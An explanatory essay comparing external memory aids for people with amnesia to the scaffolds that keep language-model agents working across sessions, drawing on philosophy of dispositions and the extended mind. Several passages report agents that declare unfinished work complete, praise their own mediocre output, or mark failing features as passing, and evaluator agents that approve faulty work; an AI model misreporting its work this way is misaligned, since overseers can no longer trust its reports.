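# Memory aids, scaffolds and agency: what external support does for people with amnesia or attention deficits and for language-model agents

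## What persistence requires and how outside aids can supply it

Persistence means continuing to pursue a goal across delays, interruptions and obstacles. Most adults manage it with an ordinary memory and a calendar. People with anterograde amnesia, a severe inability to form lasting new memories of events after brain damage, need much more help, such as notebooks, phone alarms, labels on doors and calls from relatives. Language models, the networks behind chat systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, have a roughly similar limitation, because a model keeps no record of one request when it answers the next. Engineers compensate with a *scaffold* (many call it a "harness"), software that chooses what the model sees, carries out its actions and decides when to stop. A model running with a scaffold on a task is an *agent*.

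In both cases a goal lasts for days because something outside the brain or the network stores it. It is not obvious whose persistence this is, and the answer depends partly on how much the aid does to maintain the goal.

### An errand and a program

Suppose a woman with anterograde amnesia has to renew her passport, which will take three days. On Monday morning she writes three lines in a notebook: photographs today, the doctor's signature on Tuesday at two, the post office on Wednesday. She also sets a phone alarm for each day, labelled "open notebook". She then no longer has to remember the goal or the times, because the notebook and phone store them. But she had to notice that the plan needed writing down while she still had it in mind, and she had to word it for someone who knows nothing about it, since she will have forgotten it by lunchtime.

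At one on Tuesday the phone rings. She remembers neither the photographs nor the plan, but the alarm prompts her at the right time and its label directs her to the notebook. She still has to open it, trust her own handwriting, work out the bus, and keep the errand in mind until she reaches the surgery. If she runs into a friend at the bus stop, the page in her bag won't help until she looks at it again. Once the doctor has signed, she has to tick the line before she forgets that he did.

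On Wednesday the alarm reminds her to look at the page, where one item is still unticked. She hands in the form, gets a receipt, checks it against the list and crosses out the entry. If she doesn't cross it out, she may well queue again on Thursday.

A language model might have a similar job, building a small chat website over three sessions with two features, signing in and saving old conversations. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a method for this. In the first session, the model gets a special prompt to set up the project, and it writes a list of features, all marked "failing", a start-up script and a progress file. (For a full copy of Anthropic's chat site, the list had more than 200 features.) These files stay on disk between sessions, but the model still has to turn a vague request into features that can be tested.

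When the second session opens, the model has nothing from the first in front of it. The scaffold supplies an instruction to read the progress file. According to the 2026 pages of the AI Engineer conference, which cover the same method, the model then runs the start-up script and a quick test, picks exactly one failing feature, builds it, tries it out in a browser, saves the code and marks the feature as passing. The scaffold starts the session and points to the file, but the model has to understand a note such as "Next: investigate user_management test failures" (a line from a sample file in Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude 4 models), write code that works and leave a usable note of its own. The third session repeats the process for saved conversations. The scaffold doesn't open a fourth session because no features are still marked as failing, which is the right outcome only if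 the model marked them accurately.

### Five jobs

In both stories, persistence involves the same five jobs: recording the goal, retrieving it, being prompted at the right moment, using it to choose the next action, and checking whether it has been met.

| Job | Aid for a person | Scaffold component | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the goal | Notebook entry, calendar | Feature list and progress file on disk | Notice what needs recording and word it for a reader without the background |
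| Retrieving it | Notebook page, label on a door | Code that loads notes, or a tool for reading files | Look, and understand what is there |
| Being prompted at the right moment | Phone alarm, pager, another person | Instruction at the start of a session, plan shown on every turn | Treat the prompt as a reason to act now |
| Letting it govern the next action | Checklist of small steps | Rule of one unfinished feature per session | Choose an action that serves the goal, and carry it out |
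| Checking whether it is met | Ticks, receipts | Automated tests, separate evaluator | Judge whether the evidence settles the matter |

Some people find it hard to keep written records. Some amnesic patients keep diaries, but nothing indicates that H.M., probably the best-known amnesic patient, ever did. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests, based on his language deficits, that he may have found written reminders hard to compose and to understand afterwards. Clinicians therefore teach note-keeping as a skill. *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments, describes a programme by Sohlberg and Mateer in which a 19-year-old with severe memory deficits learned the sections of a notebook, then practised making entries before using it in daily life. Language models can damage their records by overwriting them. The engineers behind the website method stored their feature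 list in JSON, a rigid data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. As AI Engineer points out, though, nothing in the format prevents overwriting.

A notebook or a notes file is a *passive store*. It holds information, but the user must remember to consult it, which is itself a memory task. *Understanding the subjective experiences of memory concern and MCI diagnosis*, a review of milder difficulties than amnesia, reports that some people could not remember to use the aids they had devised. An alarm is an *active reminder*, which delivers information at a chosen moment without the user having to look for it. It stands in for *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do an intended thing at the right time or occasion. JL, the patient in *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient*, wore his mobile phone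 round his neck as a memory aid, which spared him having to remember where he had put it.

No aid can make someone act on a goal. That takes *executive function*, the control processes that select, order and monitor actions in the service of a goal, and these can survive when memory does not. K.C., who had anterograde amnesia after a motorcycle accident in 1981, kept his working memory and executive function intact, according to *Memory as Social Glue*. Other people can state a goal correctly but fail to act on it, which psychologists call *goal neglect*. Language models can also go wrong while the goal is still available to them. When Anthropic gave an agent only a short request for a copy of its chat site, the agent tended to attempt the whole site at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. This is more a planning failure than goal neglect. The rule of one feature per session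 is a remedy, but the model still has to follow it.

Checking often gets less thought than the other requirements. A patient in *Self-management preferences in patients with mild cognitive impairment* periodically looks back through a notebook and copies unfinished tasks on to the next page. Anthropic's agents were worse at this. An agent in a later session would see that some features worked and declare the whole job finished. In a later post on building complete applications, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, and that its engineer therefore gave the checking to a separate agent instructed to be sceptical. Early versions of this evaluator found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

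### Why a model starts from nothing

After training, a model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for turning input text into probabilities for what comes next. Using the model does not change its weights. If someone sends the same text twice, the model draws its answer from the same distribution both times, whatever requests it has handled in between. Engineers call such a model *stateless*. A chat feels continuous only because the software sends the earlier conversation again with every new message.

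Resending everything works until the conversation outgrows the *context window*, the most text a model can take into account in one call. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its programming tool, that the window fills up fast and that performance degrades as it fills. A scaffold for long tasks therefore stores more than it puts in the window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that stores everything that has happened in a session log that is only ever added to, and selects or summarises part of it for the window. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* lists newer tools for carrying material across sessions, such as memory and skills, but these also load text into the window from outside.

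The model outputs a tool call as text, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The scaffold, not the model, executes the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the scaffold ends it, and it is more or less all that an agent consists of.

People in software often compare language models to people with amnesia. InfoQ (2026) quotes one of them, Artem Bredikhin, as writing that "every new context window is amnesia". This is a fair description of what carries over between sessions, but it leaves out the learning that people with amnesia can still do. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* recounts that H.M. lost the events of each day but could still acquire motor skills, and that he built up a mental map of his house by walking through it. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997)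 traces how the system of aids used by J.C., an amnesic man and co-author of the paper, grew, drawing on notes that he, his aunt and his psychologist kept over ten years. Opening the notebook can presumably become a habit for such a person, but a model with fixed weights can't form that habit, so the scaffold has to supply the instruction to read the notes in every session.

### The agent as a pair

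Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, give the arrangement a formal definition. They write the scaffold as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$, and an agent as the pair $(m, h)$, where $m$ is the model. A task $x$ begins in a state $s_0$. As long as the stopping rule $T_h(s_t)$ equals 0, the same three steps repeat:

1. The procedure $C_h$ builds a context out of the current state, so that $c_t = C_h(s_t)$.
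2. The model produces an action $a_t$, drawn from $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, its distribution of responses to that context.
3. The procedure $U_h$ carries out the action in the task environment, collects an observation $o_t$ (a test result, say) and writes the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Both results may depend on chance, as well as on $s_t$, $a_t$ and the task.

The state includes the history, files, plan, task environment and remaining budget.

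The model appears at one point in this loop, $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, and its only input is $c_t$. Only $s$ persists from one turn to the next. Of the five jobs, $U_h$ stores the record, and $C_h$ retrieves and prompts. For example, the experimental scaffold that Wang and colleagues built can place the current plan in the context on every turn. The model chooses the next action. Checking is formally the job of $T_h$, but many simple scaffolds stop when the model stops requesting tools, which leaves the checking to the model.

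The scaffold's work and the model's are less separate than the notation suggests. In the website example, the scaffold preserved the progress file, but the model wrote it, as an earlier $a_t$. $U_h$ may also call the model, for instance to summarise old history. The scaffold therefore stores the information, but the model produces some of it.

### Agency as several things at once

Persistence is one facet of agency, meaning one separable component of directed behaviour, which can be strong while others are weak. Several accounts of artificial agents work with facets and avoid a single scale. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to treat agency as something that a system simply has or lacks. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

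- *Underspecification*: how far the system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

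Many factory robots run for long stretches without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say these robots lack agency because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a different set of four properties: autonomy (acting without external direction or control), efficacy (perceiving and causally affecting an environment), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks). They grade each from 0 to 5, giving every system a profile. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gets 3 for both when equipped with tools. Both systems get 4 for goal complexity, but Claude gets 3 for generality and the car gets 2, so it would be odd to ask which is more agentic overall.

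People's abilities can be just as uneven. In The New York Review of Books, the neurologist Oliver Sacks described an amnesic patient who easily solved complex puzzles if he could do so quickly, but forgot what he was doing if they took longer. The man easily beat Sacks at checkers but got lost at chess because the moves took too long.

Neither list names persistence. Long-term planning comes close, but the woman with the passport planned well on Monday morning and would have forgotten the plan by lunchtime. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include persistence under goal complexity, which they argue memory raises by letting an agent carry out sequences of action that extend over time. They also say that the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with its environment and the tools that developers build around it. The profile therefore describes the deployed system, and the same model could have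 several profiles.

### Whether persistence belongs to the model

Philosophers call a property *intrinsic* if a thing has it whatever its surroundings, so that any exact duplicate would have it too. Mass is the usual example. Weight isn't intrinsic, since a duplicate of a brick on Earth would weigh less on the Moon.

Duplicating a person is a thought experiment, but a model can be duplicated by copying its files. Suppose two copies with the same weights begin the second session on the chat website, one with the progress file and one with an empty folder. The copy with the file continues the project by building the sign-in page, while the other has no information that a project was under way. Their weights are identical, so actually carrying a project through three sessions cannot be an intrinsic property of the model.

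That doesn't quite settle the matter, because a weaker model given the same progress file might misread it, or ignore it and start again. The ability to use notes well could well be intrinsic to the model even if the ability to finish the job is not. If persistence can be added from outside, it is unclear whether it is a property of the model at all. One could say that the model always had it and the scaffold revealed it, that it belongs to the pair $(m, h)$ and to neither part alone, or that nothing here persists and the scaffold only makes it seem so.

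## The view that agency belongs to the model and scaffolds bring it out

Suppose an engineer keeps the scaffold for the chat website but swaps in a much weaker model. The weak model might write sign-in code that doesn't work and mark the feature as passing anyway. A strong model would finish the site. Since the scaffold is identical in both runs, the difference has to come from the model.

That is the core of the case for locating agency in the model, and the contents of the scaffold strengthen it. The scaffold consists of a loop, some files and a few standing instructions, little of which is specific to websites. The decisions that make the run look like the pursuit of a goal, such as when to abandon an approach that isn't working, come from the model. On this view the scaffold only brings out the model's agency, much as a hammer blow brings out the fragility of a glass. The fragility belongs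 to the glass, since the same blow does little to a rubber ball.

But the same argument can be made by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold. Of the two identical copies in the earlier example, only the one with the progress file continued working on the site, so by the same reasoning the persistence would belong to the scaffold. When an outcome depends on two things, varying one of them shows only that it matters. Experiments that vary both can measure how much each adds. Anyone who holds that agency belongs to the model needs a reason to treat a missing progress file differently from a missing ability.

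### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists draw a distinction that seems to suit this view, between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt it to machines by defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite knowing the material because of panic.

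Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers rarely consider whether a language model that fails a test has the ability anyway, like a student who panics in an exam. The model may lack something it needs to use the ability, a competing process may interfere, or it may have too little room for computation, as when a student fails a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. They cite Hu and Frank, who tested models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Asking the models which sentence was better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities they assigned to the two, because answering the question required more than tracking the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format but shows the relevant competence in its probabilities.

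*Elicitation* applies this distinction by finding the prompts, tools and scaffold that bring out a model's best performance, and treating that performance as the nearest estimate of its competence. The gap between ordinary and elicited behaviour can be wide. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that in 300 ordinary responses, three models never resolved a problem by non-causal means such as divine intervention or unexplained coincidence, yet they could produce such solutions when given prompts designed to extract them. However, the 90 extraction prompts were an exploratory addition to the main study, and such prompts may supply much of the answer.

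Scaffolds raise the same worry. "Elicitation" implies that the capacity was already there, but a scaffold could either help a model use a capacity it has, as pen and paper help a student, or make up for one it lacks, as a crib sheet does for a student who cheats. Millière and Rathkopf's test is whether the extra demand is conceptually independent of the capacity in question, as answering questions about grammar is independent of tracking it. Remembering last week's file names is independent of being able to program, so a notes file seems a fair aid in a test of programming. Memory is much harder to separate from persistence. Retaining a goal during a delay looks like part of persisting, so a scaffold that stores the goal would supply part of what a test of persistence is meant to measure.

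### The argument from constant weights

The opposing argument is short:

1. When engineers exchange one scaffold for another, the model's weights stay the same.
2. The exchange can change whether the agent persists.
3. A property that is intrinsic to the weights can't change while the weights stay the same.
4. Therefore persistence is not intrinsic to the weights.

Premise 1 describes how the software works, and premise 3 follows from the meaning of "intrinsic". The case of the two copies makes premise 2 hard to deny. The weak point is the word "persistence", which can mean either the activity of carrying on or a disposition to carry on. A thing can have a disposition even when nothing brings it out, as sugar is soluble while it is still in its packet. Premise 2 is about the activity, so if the conclusion is about the disposition, it doesn't follow.

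The same four steps go wrong with a glass in a well-packed box, a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). The glass has the same structure with or without the packing. Whether it breaks when someone drops the box depends on the packing. So, by the argument, fragility is not intrinsic to the glass. But on the usual view the packed glass is as fragile as ever, and the packing only blocks the process that leads from a blow to a break. (Some philosophers disagree, and say that it is now disposed to break only if someone strikes it without the packing.)

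The philosopher David Lewis made this idea precise in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). He held that two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Slightly simplified, his definition is that $x$ is disposed to give response $r$ to stimulus $s$ if and only if $x$ has an intrinsic property $B$ such that, if $x$ underwent $s$ and kept $B$ for long enough, $s$ and $B$ would together cause $r$. He also required $B$ to be everything that $x$ itself contributes to the cause.

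For a language model, $B$ would be some feature of the weights, $s$ a call whose context contains legible notes, and $r$ a sensible next step towards the goal in those notes. The clause about keeping $B$ covers things that lose a disposition when tested, such as a live wire with a fast circuit-breaker. This can't happen to a model whose weights stay fixed. By Lewis's definition, then, the copy with the progress file and the copy with the empty folder have the same disposition, because either would continue the task if it had notes.

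### Whose disposition it is

The comparison with a packed glass slightly favors this view. Packing stops a glass from breaking when it otherwise would, whereas a model without notes isn't being blocked but lacks something it needs. A tennis player without a racket is a closer comparison, since she still has the general ability to play but can't play now.

But another of Lewis's examples weakens the case for locating agency in the model. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because his very big brother would hurt anyone who bothered him. Lewis attributes this disposition to the brother, since the property that would cause the harm is intrinsic to the brother. A model might be like Willie if its scaffold stores the goal, restates the next step on every turn and calls the model again until the tests pass. The model contributes to each step, but its persistence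 is mostly due to the scaffold.

Whether a model that relies on a scaffold can be called persistent depends on whether the word restricts how the outcome comes about. Lewis imagines someone who hates styrofoam and tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears one struck. It seems wrong to call the dish fragile, because fragile things break by a direct and standard process. But HIV counts as a lethal virus even though other infections cause the deaths. A model that reaches its goal by using a scaffold's notes can still be persistent if "persistent" works like "lethal", but it may not be if the word works like "fragile", since the process would then have to be direct and standard.

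Putting more into the stimulus also weakens the evidence for agency. Nearly any model is disposed to finish the website if every call contains the exact code to copy out. That disposition is intrinsic by Lewis's definition, but it is almost no evidence of agency. The claim that a model would persist if it had notes is more interesting when the notes need to spell out less.

Lewis also assumes that dispositions are always intrinsic. Sydney Shoemaker's example of a front-door key casts doubt on this. If someone changes the lock, the key can no longer open that door, although the key itself hasn't changed. The usual reply is that the key's only real disposition was to open locks of a certain type, and it still has that. Jennifer McKitrick, in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), rejects this reply and argues that weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability are extrinsic too.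 For example, a dam built upstream makes a town less vulnerable to floods without changing the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports her view. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, disagrees, partly because an object intuitively has its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. This is plausible for fragility but less so for vulnerability, since a town in such a world would seem to face few threats.

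A model's dispositions, like a key's, can be described in two ways. "Disposed to finish this website in this scaffold" is like "disposed to open Shoemaker's door", and a change to the format for tool calls might remove that disposition even if every weight stayed the same. "Disposed to carry on from clear notes" is like "disposed to fit a type of lock", and it would survive the change. The reply from dispositions blocks the argument from constant weights, but if McKitrick is right that some dispositions depend on the surroundings, calling persistence a disposition doesn't establish that it belongs to the model. The reply shows only that the model has the narrow disposition to carry on from clear notes, while someone who wants a finished website needs the wide one, which also depends on the scaffold.

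### Looking for agency inside the network

If agency is in the model, researchers should be able to find it there. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, look for it inside a different kind of system, which acts on explicit probabilities that represent its beliefs and preferences. By changing these probabilities, they produced agents with zero, intermediate and high agency in a simulated maze. They conclude that effective control has to shift from external constraints to internal preferences. Language models don't represent their preferences explicitly in this way, so a researcher would first have to locate them.

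Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a method for doing so. They want to measure agency separately from intelligence, which they think current tests of agents mix together, and they divide it into three dimensions:

- *Preference rigidity*: how consistently a system maintains its preferences and patterns of decision across tasks.
- *Independent operation*: how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, making reasonable assumptions where it might have asked for clarification.
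- *Goal persistence*: how it continues to pursue a goal despite obstacles, changing strategy when the first attempts fail.

A system could have different levels of rigidity, independence and persistence. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest an agent with a lot of persistence but little rigidity or independence.

They would take the measurements in the *residual stream*, the running set of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to as it processes text. Researchers would train linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of those numbers, on multi-step scenarios for each dimension. One probe reads the current level. Another supplies a direction $v_{d,\ell}$ for dimension $d$ at layer $\ell$, and software then pushes the stream along it:

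$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_d v_{d,\ell}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state of the stream at that layer and $\alpha_d$ is the strength of the push. Someone sets a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adjusts $\alpha_d$ until the reading probe's score reaches it. Boddy and Joseph call the result an "agency slider". They hope regulators could use the readings for mandatory tests, industry-specific limits, insurance premiums and hard ceilings.

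This proposal is still untested. As a precedent, Chen and colleagues used such probes to read and alter a chat model's representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Goal persistence is much more diffuse than a user's age, though, and may not be represented along a single direction.

Boddy and Joseph describe agency as a "system property" of the agent, but everything they would measure or adjust is inside the model. The numbers in the residual stream depend on the context as well as the weights, so a scaffold that repeated the goal on every turn could well shift the reading without changing the model. Their definition of goal persistence covers obstacles but not delays. Even with the slider at its maximum, a model would do nothing about the website in the second session if no one showed it the progress file. A scaffold could also call a model with a low setting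 repeatedly until the tests passed, and a regulator who looked only at the slider would miss this.

### What a model does without a loop

To measure how much a scaffold brings out, an evaluator needs to know what the model does without one. For many abilities, the evaluator can ask a question without providing tools and look at the answer. Persistence can't be measured this way, because without a loop nothing carries out the model's first step or calls the model again, so every model scores zero.

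In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue that intelligence belongs to agents together with their contexts, and they work through a similar case. A battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket, properly connected, are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. Barack and Jaegle find that none of the six smaller combinations of these parts has this disposition. The battery alone has a different disposition, which is to produce a current through an attached wire.

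A defender of the model can answer that batteries still differ, and that people compare them by putting each into the same circuit. That seems fair, and models can be compared in the same way by using a common scaffold. But somebody has to choose the scaffold. A loop that resends the whole history until the context window is full favours models with large windows. A loop that stops when the model requests no tool disadvantages models that pause to report their progress. Each choice assumes a different idea of "ideal conditions", and the definition of competence doesn't specify which is right.

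Even "no loop" is less clear than it sounds, because writing a single sentence takes a loop. Software has to pick each small piece of text from the model's probabilities, append it and run the network again. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design can't solve many sequential problems in a single pass, and that writing out intermediate steps extends what they can do. They also describe Huginn, an experimental model with a loop inside the network itself. When completing a sentence about glow sticks in jars, it favoured the wrong word after a few rounds and the right one after more. Hardly anyone would call the loop that writes a sentence a scaffold, while the loop that opens a second session plainly is one. What the model can do therefore depends on which loops count as part of it. It couldn't finish a sentence without the sentence-writing loop, but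 it might finish the website if the loop that opens a second session were also included.

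## The view that agency belongs to the model together with its scaffold

If it is hard to say which loops are part of a model, we could count whatever does the agent's work as part of the agent, whether it is inside the network or outside it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed something similar for people. Applied to the website project, their approach implies that the pair $(m, h)$, the model running with its scaffold, is what persists, and that the progress file belongs to this pair roughly as a memory belongs to a person.

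### Otto and his notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second, and rotating it on the screen about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, so the rotation helps them think. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They hold that the implant's rotation would plainly be part of her thinking, and that rotation by button differs only in happening outside her skull. Philosophers call the general rule the *parity principle*: if part of the world functions as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

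Clark and Chalmers's main example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears of the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. They argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

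Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook, because it adds a step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin in but walks to 51st Street because he once wrote it down by mistake. The twins' beliefs differ although nothing in their heads does, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that the belief is not in the head. Their argument has the same structure as the argument from constant weights, but is about people.

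### The four conditions and a progress file

Not every useful document is part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

1. He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

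The progress file meets the first condition, mostly because the scaffold has a standing instruction to read it. Otto consults his notebook routinely, whereas a model with only a tool for opening files might start writing code without reading the progress file. But the condition doesn't depend on why the file is consulted regularly, so the model and scaffold can meet it together even if the model alone would not.

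The agent can easily access its notes while the file is short, because one command loads the whole file into the context window. After months of work the notes might not fit, so the agent would have to search them and could miss the entry it needed. This difficulty need not disqualify the notes. Clark and Chalmers describe Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and say that she still has beliefs if she can retrieve them without great difficulty.

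Reading notes and remembering are also harder to tell apart in a language model than in Otto. Otto has to see the page, and a critic might say that seeing is different from remembering. A model's earlier output and the contents of a file both reach it as text in its context, and it processes them in the same way, apart from labels that mark where each came from.

A good agent is designed to meet the third condition only partly. The website agent's opening test can expose mistakes in its notes. An agent that accepted every "passing" in the file would fit Clark and Chalmers's description better but would probably build a worse website. People also check their memories, so perhaps endorsing the notes by default is enough. But people with memory loss don't always do even that. Clive Wearing, a musician with profound amnesia, distrusted his own diary.

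Past endorsement is the hardest condition to establish. Nobody knows whether language models are conscious, and if they aren't, no progress file meets the condition as written. Without the word "consciously", the file comes closer to meeting it, because an earlier session of the same model wrote the entries to record what it had concluded. A line added by an engineer would still not meet it. Clark and Chalmers themselves call this condition arguable, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with memory, and they allow that one could drop it.

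That leaves the progress file as an intermediate case, for which Clark and Chalmers expect no definite answer. Their conditions also don't cover how many memory stores a model can have. Otto has one notebook, and they conclude that Otto himself extends into it. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with its own progress file and no access to the others. It would be odd to say that the model believes everything in all of them. The belief that this particular sign-in page works is better attributed to one running pair of model and scaffold, so if the argument from Otto succeeds here, it supports attributing beliefs to that pair rather than to an extended model.

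### From belief to will

Otto's notebook gives him an address, but the wish to see the exhibition is his own. Persistence requires the goal to last, and in the passport errand the notebook preserved the goal too. Clark and Chalmers barely discuss goals being kept outside the person, though they remark that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold part of the customer's desires.

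In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, Heath and Anderson extend the argument to self-control. They point out that most people can't multiply 43 by 87 in their heads, although they can do each of the four small multiplications involved, because they can't hold four results in memory and then add them up. With a pencil they can do it easily. Heath and Anderson think self-control works in much the same way, and that what looks like willpower is often the result of arranging one's life to need less of it. They call this *distributed willpower*.

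Some of these arrangements are mental, such as turning a chore into a game, but Heath and Anderson find many more in the environment. *Triggers*, such as running shoes left in front of the coffee maker, set off a routine. *Chutes*, such as running clothes laid out the evening before, make the right action easier. *Ladders*, such as deleting the bookmarks for distracting sites, make wasteful actions harder. Other people help too. Deadlines work even when everyone knows they are artificial, and couples often give each other what Heath and Anderson call a "license to nag".

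Software scaffolds have close counterparts to triggers, chutes and ladders. An instruction to read the progress file is a trigger. The rule of one feature per session is a chute, because it leaves the agent with a task small enough to start on. A scaffold that kept a session open until every test passed would be a ladder.

Heath and Anderson's best evidence comes from college students, who procrastinate much more than the general public, especially in their first two years. Yet this predicts little about their work habits in other settings. Heath and Anderson suggest that students have just left behind the parents, routines and familiar places that used to keep them working. This is plausible, but the evidence isn't experimental, and students might grow out of the habit. If Heath and Anderson are right, self-discipline is a feature of people in particular contexts with suitable supports,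 and a test of unaided persistence would be a poor standard for anyone.

People can set up their own aids, but Heath and Anderson point out that many of the most effective supports are ones people didn't choose for themselves. For example, it was easier to go to bed on time when television stations stopped broadcasting at around midnight and the buses stopped running. By that standard, a model's scaffold can support the agent's persistence even though engineers built it.

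The comparison has limits, though. Procrastinators put off washing the dishes because the chore seems worse when it's time to do it than it did beforehand, but they remember that they meant to do it and can regret the delay. Someone who lost her calendar, her deadlines and her nagging partner would get less done, but she would still remember the next day what she had wanted to do. A model without a scaffold wouldn't even run a second time. Heath and Anderson show that relying on support is normal, but the amount of support may still matter.

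People can also internalize an aid through long use, which a model with fixed weights can't do. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who have used an abacus for so long that they can calculate without one, sometimes still moving their fingers slightly.

### Agency as something people attribute

Some social scientists would say that even the model and its scaffold together are too small a unit. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that the common view of agency as an individual property of an AI model is incoherent. They say agency arises in social interaction, when people treat something as answerable for what it does, and that whether it counts as an agent can change with the observer and the setting. They also object to describing systems as having more or less agency, and criticise Chan and colleagues and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who list graded properties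 and so treat agency as something a system has.

Timaite and Castelle draw part of their evidence from linguistic anthropology. Some languages, including Samoan, mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use these markings to study whom speakers treat as agents, and in which situations. Timaite and Castelle also cite a sociology experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who talked with ChatGPT attributed agency to it and others didn't. They regard California's decisions to grant and then withdraw permission for driverless cars as a society licensing a limited kind of agency and then revoking it.

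Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions of agency from AI research in the 1990s, using a scheme from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, and having a right or a duty to act. All six definitions include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any more of the scheme, adding anticipation and duty.

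This evidence shows that people disagree about what counts as an agent and that the answer affects who gets blamed, but it doesn't show that being an agent consists in being treated as one. People can disagree about facts that don't depend on their opinions, such as which mushrooms are poisonous. Timaite and Castelle say that the older definitions are incoherent if accountability is fundamental to the concept of agency, but a researcher who defines agency by planning and persistence can reject that premise. In the example of the two copies, the one with the progress file builds the sign-in page whether or not anybody holds it accountable.

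Their argument is stronger when it concerns responsibility. They suspect that companies may find it convenient to call a model an agent, because blame can then shift from the company to the network. They also ask whether it would make sense to blame an agent whose model can't learn from the blame, or to rely on its explanation of what it did when such explanations may have little to do with what produced its output. If the website agent deletes a customer's saved conversations, the people who built and ran the scaffold can answer for it in a sense that neither the model alone nor the model and scaffold together can.

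### Whose goal the aid maintains

Accountability becomes a practical problem when someone else maintains the aid. Suppose the daughter of the woman with the passport takes over her notebook. The daughter thinks her mother shouldn't travel, so she leaves out the visit to the post office. Her mother opens the notebook whenever the alarm rings, reads it easily and trusts it completely, but she is now carrying out her daughter's plan. Her use of the notebook meets the first three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions and fails only the fourth, because she never endorsed the shortened list. Clark and Chalmers were willing to give up that condition for beliefs, but it seems much harder to give up for goals.

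Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis faced a similar problem in their 2009 work on people with cognitive disabilities. They proposed that a trustee could serve as a *mental prosthesis*. An artificial leg does some of the work of a missing one without replacing its owner's choices. Similarly, the trustee would do part or even all of a person's reasoning about what is good for her, while keeping the trustee's own ideas and personality out of the result. They also limited what a prosthesis may do, contrasting running blades, which imitate a runner's feet, with wheels, which would get her to the finish by another means.

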